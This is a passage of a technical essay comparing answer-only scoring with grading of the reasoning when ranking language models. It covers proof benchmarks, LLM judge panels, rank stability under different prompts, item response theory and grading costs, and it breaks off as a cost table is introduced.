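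If one model's accuracy is far enough above another's, an evaluator can trust the ranking without knowing each model's unsound share. The shares in the table range from 8.2% to 44.1%, so the right side of the condition is at most 1.64. In 25 of the 55 pairs, one model's accuracy is more than 1.64 times the other's. An evaluator who expected shares within that range could have ranked those pairs from the answers alone.

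The tau of 0 among the top five models is weak evidence against answer-only scoring, because their accuracies lie within 4.1 points of one another. With about 321 solutions per model, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so another set of equally hard problems could easily have reordered these models.

By a rough count from the published figures, accuracy separates about 36 of the 55 pairs of models and derivation-adjusted accuracy about 37. This count treats the models' results as independent and uses a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, with no correction for the number of pairs. Neither score separates any of the five pairs that swapped. On this evidence, the more expensive score separates models hardly any better overall, though comparing the models item by item would probably separate more pairs under both scores.

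Grading the reasoning reveals a difference in how the leading models reach their answers. The share judged unsound is 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi K3. This difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. Errors by the judging panel could still explain it, because the panel's error rates for these two models are unknown.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from fifth to second should be read with caution because Gemini is one of the three judges, along with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and the panel's voting rule makes the judges' own solutions harder to flag. If Gemini's unsound share were 13.6% instead of 8.2%, it would drop into a tie with GPT-5.5. But the voting rule is probably not the main reason for Gemini's low rate, since a single outside judge flagged 13.4% of its solutions on a similar set of problems, close to the panel's 14.1%.

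Leaving out the three judges removes this problem. The other eight models make 28 pairs, two of which swap order, so tau is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. One swapped pair is DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave no answer to 22.7% of the problems because its reasoning ran too long. If its 45.7% accuracy covers only the problems it answered, counting the rest as wrong would lower it to about 35%. That drop is nearly as large as the one from discounting its shortcuts, so evaluators need to decide how to score missing answers before they grade the reasoning.

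### Proofs graded by people

Human grading avoids the errors of an LLM panel but usually covers fewer items. For IMProofBench, Schmitt and colleagues compared expert grades for proofs with automatic marks for follow-up questions on 45 problems. For the problem about graphs with three edges, for example, the follow-up questions ask for the number of graphs when the genus is 3, 8 or 10,000. A model can answer these by evaluating a long sum on a computer, without finding the closed formula.

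The correlation between the follow-up marks and the expert grades was 0.51, so the follow-up marks account for about a quarter (0.51² ≈ 0.26) of the variation in the expert grades. Schmitt and colleagues call final answers "a useful proxy for model ability", but think human grading gives a more refined view. That seems fair for comparing models, although a correlation of 0.51 would be far too low for deciding whether a particular proof is good. Noise in single grades also lowers the correlation, and much of that noise averages out when each model's marks cover many problems.

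GPT-5.4 ranked first on both measures, scoring 75% on the follow-up questions and giving complete proofs for 49% of the benchmark's 77 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave complete proofs for 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 32%. The 3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a standard error of about 8 points if their results are treated as independent. Expert grading therefore does little to separate these two models, because better grading of each problem cannot make up for having so few problems.

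*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides a much clearer case against answer-only scoring. It contains more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Thirteen judges, all with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the final stages of national selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. One part uses 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally scores only final answers, and there the judges graded only solutions that had the right answer.

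Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on the answers, but only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a valid proof. When a valid proof was required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. (The two o3 figures are consistent if the 59.5% covers all the problems and o3's accuracy on answers was about 85%.) With unsound shares of 8% and 30%, the right side of the condition is 0.92/0.70, so o3's accuracy on answers would have had to be 31% higher than Gemini's, in relative terms, for the two to tie when proofs were required.

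In this case, scoring the reasoning separates two models that answer-only scoring leaves nearly tied. The gap between 8% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is roughly four standard errors with about 100 graded solutions per model. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

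The result depends partly on the standard of proof. The prompt asked for full solutions, and the judges allowed only limited omissions. A model that finds answers by good but incomplete arguments would score badly under this standard, but might still be an excellent choice for someone who needs only the answers.

### Models that use tools

For models that use search engines, calculators and other tools, the evidence is less direct. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 485 tasks that require a chain of tool calls. They found a correlation of 0.63 between the models' accuracy on final answers and their accuracy on intermediate steps.

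The step score, however, is closer to a test of judging than to reasoning-aware scoring, because it does not grade the models' own reasoning. People had corrected faulty steps written by an older model, and each tested model had to choose between the faulty step and the corrected one. A model can be good at recognizing a better step and bad at producing one, or the reverse.

The rankings also differ more than one might expect from 0.63. In the published results, 32 of the 120 pairs of models swap places between the two rankings, which makes tau 0.47. Mistral Large 2 came second on steps and ninth on answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth on steps and fourth on answers. Llama 3.1 70B came sixth on steps and fourteenth on answers. Nath and colleagues note that the Llama models sometimes called tools in the wrong format or stopped early, which would lower their accuracy on answers without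 affecting their choice between two written steps.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the reasoning score adds anything to what an evaluator already knows. Yan, Wang and colleagues measured this in November 2026 in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*. They had small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters write tests for known bugs in seven software projects. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes after the fix. The models could see only the faulty code, so they could check that a test failed, but not that it failed for the right reason.

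Of the 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that ran and failed as required. The researchers then applied the real fix, ran each test twice, and ran it against an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests passed once the bug was fixed and still failed after the unrelated change. A judge therefore had a lot of room to improve on the visible outcome by reading how the model had worked.

Yan and colleagues first predicted these 208 successes from the visible outcome and the cost of each attempt, measured by length, time and number of turns. This gave an AUROC of 0.826. They then added the score of an LLM judge that had read the whole attempt, without seeing the verdict or the fix:

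| Judge of the attempt | Increase in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning before it scores | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Only the largest judge clearly added information, and much of that information was available without a judge. When the researchers also based the prediction on eight simple measures of behaviour, such as how many files the model had read and how many tests it had run, the largest judge's contribution fell to 0.020, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.048.

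The judge's score was most useful when the visible outcome was least informative about whether an attempt had really succeeded. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, 42.0% of those with above-median scores were real successes, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The gain also varied with the model being judged, from 0.110 for the 4B model to 0.012 for the 14B model.

When the largest judge was told whether the test had run and failed, the AUROC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. An evaluator who saw only the higher figure might credit the judge with insight when its score largely repeated the test result it had been given.

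These results concern single attempts, and a score that predicts their outcomes slightly better may not rank models better. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the successes, and today's strongest models might judge such attempts much better than a 32B model. Still, evaluators could usefully copy the design, which measures how much the judge's score improves a prediction that already uses all the information available at no extra cost.

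### Near the ceiling

Answer-only scores do little to separate the best models when those models get nearly everything right, though they can still pick out weak ones. On EngTrace, the top five models score between 0.969 and 0.988, and only three of their ten pairs differ significantly after Holm's correction. Across all eleven models, 36 of the 55 pairs do.

When models answer nearly every question correctly, scoring their reasoning can help separate them, because small differences in how often the reasoning is unsound then decide the ranking. It cannot help if nearly all the reasoning is sound too. On the easy mathematics problems, where accuracy was 99.5%, Ren and colleagues flagged shortcuts in only 0.5% of the solutions, so removing those would leave almost as little room for models' scores to differ.

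A process score can also spread out the leading models without showing which of them reasons better. On EngTrace, answer accuracy separates GPT-5.4 mini (0.969) from Qwen3-235B (0.899), but both score 0.892 on milestone coverage, which measures how closely a model follows the reference solution's route.

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest coverage, at 0.922, compared with 0.899 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference is not significant. It became significant when Gull and colleagues counted only exact matches with the milestones, then lost significance once they excluded milestones that a model's own route did not need. The arithmetic check flags 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's, although Claude writes out more checkable calculations. Claude does better on milestones and DeepSeek on arithmetic, and neither measure shows which model reasons more soundly.

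Other qualities of a proof correlate even less with accuracy. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) rated models on 382 competition problems for how concise, easy to follow, varied and light on calculation their proofs were. Each of these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs, for example, were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The extra length could matter a great deal to a reader, but it doesn't make a proof unsound. A low correlation with accuracy is therefore not evidence that a score measures soundness.

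Petrov and colleagues compared two proofs only when both were correct and complete. When they dropped this rule, the five most accurate models did worse than before in 18 of 20 comparisons, because wrong proofs are often short and simple. Evaluators who rate the quality of reasoning should apply the same filter, or they may reward wrong reasoning for being short and simple.

Another response to the ceiling is to give hard items more weight. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) had a weak model, Mistral 7B, answer each item twice, once with the answer included in the prompt. It sorted the items by whether Mistral's answers and reasoning were right, then chose weights that widened the gaps between other models' scores. A simpler version sorted the items by the answers alone. The table gives the average gap between neighbouring models, in percent.

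| Benchmark | No weights | Weights from answers alone | Weights from answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 5.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| MMLU | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Weights based on answers alone did about as well as the full method on three of the four benchmarks. Etzine and colleagues suggest them as a cheaper alternative but note that the full method is more consistent. The table shows only whether one weak model's reasoning helps to pick out useful items, because neither version grades the reasoning of the models being compared.

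The wider gaps also overstate how much better the weighted scores separate models. On ARC-Challenge, 159 of the 1,166 items carry 72% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective number of items, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 290. With a quarter as many effective items, the standard error roughly doubles, and it grows further because the models' results vary more on the hard items. The average gap grew 2.7 times, so the larger standard error may cancel most of the apparent improvement. The evaluators also chose the weights to make the gaps large, and would need to test them on new models to show that the gain is real.

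### Solving every version of a problem

Testing models on several versions of each problem can separate the top models more clearly while still scoring only their answers. On EngTrace, a strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model answers all 15 versions correctly. If a model succeeded on each version independently with probability p, it would solve all 15 with probability p¹⁵. The table compares that prediction with the actual results, using average accuracy for p. The comparison is approximate because EngTrace gives half credit for partly correct answers.

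| Model | Average accuracy | All 15 right, predicted | All 15 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 82% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 74% | 83% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 20% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 4% | 31% |

The eleven models' strict scores range from 31% to 90%, while their average accuracy ranges from 81% to 99%. The strict scores are higher than predicted because failures cluster on certain problems. No model failed all 15 versions of more than five of the 150 problems, so the models differ mostly in how reliably they solve problems they can solve at least once.

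GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini are 0.3 points apart in average accuracy but 13 points apart in strict score. GLM-5.3-Flash's failures are concentrated on fewer problems than GPT-5.4 mini's. For an engineer who will run the same kind of calculation many times with new inputs, how the failures are distributed may matter more than the average.

The strict score is also noisier because it gives one mark per problem instead of 15. Assuming the models' results are independent, GPT-5.4 mini trails each of the other four leaders by 2.4 to 4.1 standard errors, but those four are all within 1.7 standard errors of one another. Most of the extra separation among the top five therefore comes from GPT-5.4 mini, and the strict-score differences among the other four are too small to show which is best.

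The strict score also magnifies scoring errors. If a program marked 1% of correct answers wrong at random, average accuracy would fall by about one point, but a model that solved everything would fail 14% of the problems under the strict score. Evaluators should therefore check the answer marked wrong whenever a model gets 14 of a problem's 15 versions right, because a single scoring error is enough to make it fail the problem.

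## Why the result differs from one benchmark to another

Answer-only scores separated most of the models on EngTrace, but on competition problems Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored nearly the same, although they differed widely in how often they gave valid proofs. Shortcut rates and ceilings explain part of this difference between benchmarks. Even a careful comparison of the two kinds of score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how they will compare on another, because rankings can change with the prompt, different measures of reasoning can disagree, and some benchmarks have few items that separate the models.

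### Rankings change with the prompt

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, ranked nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks under four conditions: a prompt asking for the answer directly, a prompt with worked examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning at two temperatures. (Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always picks the most likely one.) Under each condition, they ranked the models once by accuracy and once by an LLM judge's score for the reasoning. The table shows how well the rankings from different conditions agreed.

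| Benchmark | Spearman's rho, reasoning score | Spearman's rho, accuracy | Model pairs reversed, reasoning score | Model pairs reversed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.37 | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.76 | 0.26 | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| GPQA | 0.36 | 0.24 | 36.1% | 39.4% |
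| CommonsenseQA | 0.78 | 0.63 | 17.6% | 24.1% |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.49 | 19.9% | 29.9% |

Scoring the reasoning made rankings much steadier on GSM8K but made no difference on AQuA. On GPQA neither ranking was very reliable, because the share of pairs reversed was close to the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

Faulty answer extraction probably explains much of the instability in accuracy. Phi-4 scored 93.0% on GSM8K at temperature 0 and 64.6% at 0.7, yet the judge gave its reasoning 89.5 out of 100 at the higher temperature. A model that reasons that well should not miss a third of grade-school problems, so the extraction program probably failed to recognize many right answers. On AQuA, two models scored 11.0% and 3.5% at temperature 0, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They scored 42.1% and 26.8% at 0.7 but ranked eighth and ninth both times, so AQuA's stable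 accuracy ranking does not show that the accuracies were right.

Better answer matching can make model rankings more consistent across prompts without grading the reasoning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored multiple-choice answers first by the probabilities the models assigned to the options, and then with an LLM judge that only compared the written answer with the reference answer. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation (rho) between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. On the MATH dataset, where a program already recognized equivalent expressions, rho was 0.96 with either scoring method.

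So any grader that reads the whole response may have the advantage that Pathak and colleagues found for the reasoning score. They could test this by having a judge match only the final answers in the same responses, but they report no such comparison. The judge would also need checking, because LLM judges are themselves sensitive to how they are prompted (*JudgeSense*, 2026).

The result also depends on which models are compared. When Hua and colleagues added three stronger commercial models to the four open ones, rho on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.50 to 0.90. A much stronger model will rank above a weak one with almost any prompt.

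Some sensitivity to the prompt is real. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edited prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra line breaks, and a single edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the rankings most, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.63 to 0.67 between old and new. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance in whether answers were correct came from differences between versions of the same item, while on ARC and three other benchmarks most of it came from differences between items. The within-item shares are upper bounds on the effect of the edits, because each prompt ran only once and models also vary between attempts. Scoring the reasoning wouldn't remove the problem, since the edits also lowered the judged quality of Claude Opus 4.5's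 reasoning.

On short benchmarks, variation between attempts can change how models rank. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ran 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-problem mathematics contests. With the prompt unchanged, rankings from a single attempt per problem agreed with the ranking from all 80 at a Kendall's tau of about 0.78 to 0.86, even with the best ranking methods, so chance alone reversed about 7% to 11% of model pairs. GSM8K is far longer, so chance should reverse fewer pairs there, and the 33.3% in the table needs another explanation.

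### Is a larger gap a better measurement?

Pathak and colleagues also claim that scoring the reasoning separates models that accuracy leaves tied. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities: faithfulness (internal consistency), coherence, utility (whether each step helps) and factuality. The reasoning score is

(sum of the four marks − 4) / 16,

which runs from 0 to 1 and which they usually multiply by 100. For the Filtered Reasoning Score, they sample 16 responses per problem, rank all of a model's responses on the benchmark by confidence, and average the reasoning scores of a sample from the top 10%. Confidence here is the average probability of the least likely tenth of the words in a response.

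The best example is two 7-billion-parameter models with the same accuracy on MATH500, 63.6%. One, here called R1-Qwen-7B, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and has a filtered score of 94.0, while the other, Qwen2.5-Math, has 77.5. The 16.5-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so random variation in the sampled responses is unlikely to explain it.

But the gap depends on the filter. When the same judge scored randomly chosen responses, Qwen2.5-Math scored higher than R1-Qwen-7B, 79.5 to 74.8. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B's confidence was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-Math's hardly differed. The filter therefore probably selected more right answers from R1-Qwen-7B than from Qwen2.5-Math. The judge has the reference answer and can mark down wrong answers, so part of the 16.5 points may be a difference in accuracy between the two models' selected responses.

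The broader evidence has a selection problem, because choosing pairs of models that one score barely separates makes almost any other score look better at separating them. Of the 216 comparisons between two models on one benchmark, 34 have an accuracy gap of at most 5 points, and the filtered score shows a larger gap in 28 of those. The published figures show the same effect in reverse, with 47 pairs within 5 points of each other on the filtered score and a larger accuracy gap in 43 of them. Some of those accuracy gaps must come from failed extraction, so a larger gap is not necessarily a better measurement.

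Two responses in the study show what the judge penalizes. In one, Phi-4-Reasoning was asked how many pages a day a man reads if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. It divided 249 by 3 to get the correct answer, 83, then repeated a phrase about producing its final answer for some 8,600 characters. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, for a reasoning score of 31 out of 100. In the other, a small model first gave the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 as 4, then corrected it to 12 after a second method gave a different result. The judge gave it 2 on all four measures, for a score of 25.

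Both responses are tedious to read, and a user might well want a model that avoids them. But the first fully justifies its answer, and the second might well pass under *PHYRD*'s rule of ignoring errors that a model explicitly corrects, so a low score here can result from untidy writing as well as unsound reasoning.

Pathak and colleagues tested for the influence of style. They measured how much better a judge rated a model's most confident response than a random one, and the filtered score had a correlation of 0.49 with this difference. The correlation fell to 0.31 after they controlled for length, vocabulary and repetition. Without those controls, it was 0.37 when a judge from another company marked the responses. The score clearly captures more than those three features and one judge's taste. But the test concerns which responses a model is confident in, so it doesn't show whether gaps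 between models reflect how sound their reasoning is.

The validation of the judge against human annotators is also limited. The judge's marks were within one point of the annotators' marks 78% of the time, but two random marks on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The annotators also saw the reference answer.

The reasoning score has one advantage, which is its precision. With 25 problems, a model's accuracy typically varied by about 9 points from sample to sample, while its reasoning score varied by less than 4. That makes the reasoning score attractive for small samples if it measures the right thing. All nine models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about how today's strongest models would compare.

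### Two measures of reasoning can disagree

A model trained to rate each step of a solution could replace the rubric. Pathak and colleagues tried one such model, Math-Shepherd, on their four mathematics benchmarks. Across the nine models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.15 with the filtered rubric score when it rated all responses, and 0.78 when it rated only the confident ones.

The comparison can't quite support the conclusion that the filter matters more than the choice of grader, because the rubric score was filtered both times. In the first comparison, the two graders scored different responses. The rubric's unfiltered and filtered scores correlate at only 0.45 across all six benchmarks, so the filter alone could cause much of the disagreement. A fair test would have both graders score the same random responses.

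The 0.78 also comes from just one of three ways of combining the step ratings, which uses only the last step. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.15 and from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 for 0.78, so the two overlap.

Phi-4-Reasoning's rank depends heavily on which responses are scored. It ranks first with the step-scoring model on all responses and with the rubric on random responses, but sixth with the rubric on filtered responses. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, which raises the confidence measure, so the filter selects the responses with long loops. A step scorer can still rate these highly because each repeated statement is valid on its own.

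Ratings within a single rubric agree far more, but they provide little independent support for one another. Faithfulness, coherence and utility had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, and ranking the models on faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four ratings (0.994). Factuality was more distinct, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three. One judge gave all four ratings in a single reply, so they are closer to two separate measurements than four.

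When answer scores and reasoning scores agree on a new benchmark, the agreement has been shown only for the measure of reasoning used. A second measure with different weaknesses is a much better check than more ratings from the same judge. On EngTrace, for example, milestones and arithmetic checks favoured different models.

### Some benchmarks have few items that separate models

Only items on which two models get different results help to separate them. If there are d such items, the better model must win more than about 1.96√d more of them than the other model for its lead to exceed 1.96 standard errors. A split of 60 to 40 is enough when d is 100, but a split of at least 18 to 7 is needed when d is 25.

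Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, estimated how many items are useful in this way for eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They call an item simple if the smallest model answers it correctly, difficult if the largest does not, and intermediate otherwise. Intermediate items make up 20.7% of GPQA and 34.8% of GSM8K.

Each figure is the largest model's published score minus the smallest's, such as 47.47% − 26.77% for GPQA, not a count of items. It is the minimum share of items on which the two models differ, and it equals the actual share only if the largest model solved everything the smallest did. If one model gets 27 of 100 items right and another gets 47, they differ on at least 20 items but could differ on as many as 74.

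Hu and colleagues also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning and looked for items that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Such reversals were among the patterns they labelled abnormal, which made up 65.85% of GPQA and 13.16% of GSM8K. GPQA therefore has many items that some models get right and others get wrong, but on most of them success doesn't consistently follow model size.

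They take these reversals as a sign that models memorized some items in training. Guessing is a simpler explanation for many of them. GPQA questions have four options. If none of the eight models knows the answer and each guesses independently, the results fit the expected pattern (all wrong up to some size and all right from there on) with probability

(0.75⁹ − 0.25⁹) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15.

So 85% of such items would look abnormal without any memorization. GSM8K asks for a number, which is much harder to guess.

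Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduce the role of luck in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later study with the same first author. They collected 20 responses per item from each of six models and flagged items only when the reversals were too large to be plausibly due to chance. They did this with three different sets of models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
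|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so the lowest figures are about what chance would produce. About half of GPQA's items still break the order, which fits the instability of both rankings in the first table. Some of the flagged items the researchers inspected had wrong reference answers or duplicate options. Other reversals may be genuine, for instance when a model weaker overall knows more chemistry. GSM8K's figures range from 3.8% to 28.1%, so an item that works well within one family of models may work badly across families.

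Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes both properties of an item. In its common two-parameter form, a model of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates models. The item's information about ability is a²p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. An item that a model answers correctly 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time, for the same a. The same item can therefore be useful for comparing weak models and nearly useless for strong ones.

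In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 extended this approach to several abilities at once with *BenchMIRT*, which analyses the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about each benchmark's purpose, it found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. For example, results on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety benchmarks, followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the models' strengths as the full set.

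The plain average score predicted the order of models on held-out questions slightly better than the item response analysis did, as Ai2 acknowledges. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that the standard methods come from human testing, which has many test-takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions. An evaluator with ten models can still count the items on which two of them differ, but should not rely on fitted values of a and b for each item.

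### What to check on each new benchmark

These checks apply to the specific models being compared and should come before the previous section's test, which compares the answer-only ranking with the reasoning ranking. The order of the checks matters because an error in matching answers can look like sensitivity to the prompt or a difference between answers and reasoning.

| Check | Sign of failure |
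|---|---|
| Score the same responses with a second method of answer matching | The order of the models changes, or a multiple-choice score falls well below guessing |
| Rank the models under several prompts, and repeat one prompt several times | Rankings from different prompts agree clearly less than rankings from repeats of the same prompt |
| Count the items on which the leading models differ | The lead is smaller than about 1.96√d items |
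| Give each model several attempts at those items, and inspect any where a weaker model keeps beating a stronger one | Many reversals persist, or the reference answers prove wrong |
| Score the reasoning in the same random responses with two different kinds of grader, neither of which sees the reference answer | The graders put the models in different orders |
| Remove repetition and abandoned attempts from some sound responses and grade them again | The marks rise noticeably, so the score partly measures tidiness |

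## What each method costs and how to combine them

Each new model adds the cost of generating its responses, matching its answers, and having an LLM or an expert read its reasoning. Writing the items and their reference solutions is a one-time cost that benchmark makers can spread over all the models they test.

### Prices and hours

Generating a response can cost anything from about a cent to hundreds of dollars. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's price in March 2026 as $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a 1,000-token solution to a school problem costs 1.5 cents and a 20,000-token attempt at an olympiad problem costs 30 cents. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that calls several leading models to write and check each proof. Its run on ten research problems cost $3,186, or about $320 per problem.

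Matching answers with a program costs almost nothing. Using an LLM adds little to the cost because it reads and writes few words. Frohn measured calls of about 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, roughly the size of an answer comparison. A thousand such calls cost $0.27 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $3.22 with GPT-5.4, both without extra reasoning.

The price of having an LLM read the reasoning depends mainly on the model. In May 2026, Grayzel paid $0.0016 per olympiad proof for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and $0.162 for Claude Opus 4.7, about a hundred times as much (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*). In the Open Proof Corpus, at 2025 prices, Dekoninck and colleagues paid $118 for GPT-5 to grade a set of proofs and under $4 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was right on 89.3% of them and Qwen3-235B on 81.8%, compared with 90.4% for human judges.

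Expert grading is by far the most expensive method. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to referee 39 solutions, with at least two referees for each, which took up to 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per solution. One of the organizers told Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". One reason may be that, according to the referees' reports, the solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly.

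Reference solutions take expert time too. For First Proof, each problem's author wrote a proof of up to eight pages, and another expert checked it. Humanity's Last Exam drew on nearly 1,000 experts and a $500,000 prize pool, according to *EternalMath* (2026), which works out at $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. *EternalMath* generates problems from published theorems with LLM calls and checks them by program, so people only audit the results. Converting existing exams is also fairly cheap. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) reports that 23 annotators were paid about $14,000 in total to turn Korean professional exams into benchmark items over eight working days.

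### What a cheap judge needs

A cheap judge can grade as well as an expensive one if it has a good rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six inexpensive configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. With a full rubric, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave much the same marks.

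Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. The judges agreed as well as before when they had the official answer but not the detailed criteria. Without the official answer, their reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 would mean the judges were interchangeable), and marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum.

No human marked these answers, so the experiment shows that the judges were consistent, but not whether they were right. It also provides little evidence about how judges handle correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found that judges with a reference answer rely heavily on comparing conclusions, and in these cases the conclusions match. Lin's result is therefore better evidence for cheap answer matching than for cheap grading of reasoning.

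Grayzel comes closer to the second question, because the judges there passed or failed whole proofs, with a reference proof to compare against. On 200 olympiad proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders on 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. Failing every proof would have matched the graders on 71.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheaper model, averaged 85.1% over four runs, so the two models agree with the graders about equally often. The expensive judges were slightly better at ranking proofs by quality.

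Cheap judges still pass bad proofs. On the full set of 1,000, Grayzel passed a proof only if three cheap judges all approved it, yet human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. A majority vote passed 91% of the good proofs, up from 78% under the unanimous rule, but a quarter of its passes were wrong. The unanimous rule suits an evaluator whose priority is that credited proofs are sound.

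More elaborate grading procedures seem to be poor value. In the April 2026 RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five ways of prompting an LLM to grade open-ended work on four expert-graded benchmarks. A single plain rubric reduced the marking error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the criteria into separate judgements or optimizing the prompt automatically did worse. In several cases the plain rubric matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Frohn found that a majority vote of seven calls to the same judge raised its kappa by 0.02 at most, for seven times the price.

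An evaluator with a little extra money should therefore spend it on reference solutions before a stronger judge or more votes. A benchmark that has only final answers lacks the reference proofs that Grayzel's judges used, so someone would have to write them.

### Comparing the methods at equal cost

Money spent on grading could buy more items instead. For two models, let D be the gap between their average marks and v the standard deviation of the difference between their marks on an item. Let g be the cost per item of generating both responses and s the cost of grading them. A budget B then pays for B/(g + s) items. The gap is D√n/v standard errors for n items, so its square is

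B × (D/v)² / (g + s).

The better method has the larger (D/v)²/(g + s). For the invented models A and B from the first section, (D/v)² is 0.029 when only the answers count and 0.078 when the reasoning must also be sound. The second figure is 2.7 times the first, so scoring the reasoning is worthwhile if it multiplies the total cost per item by less than 2.7. If answer matching is free, grading the reasoning can cost up to 1.7 times as much as generating the response.

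The table applies this to the prices above and to assumed fees of $50 for an expert to read an olympiad proof and $600 for a day and a half of refereeing. The last column gives the budget that answer-only scoring would need to separate A and B equally well, as a multiple of the budget for scoring the reasoning.

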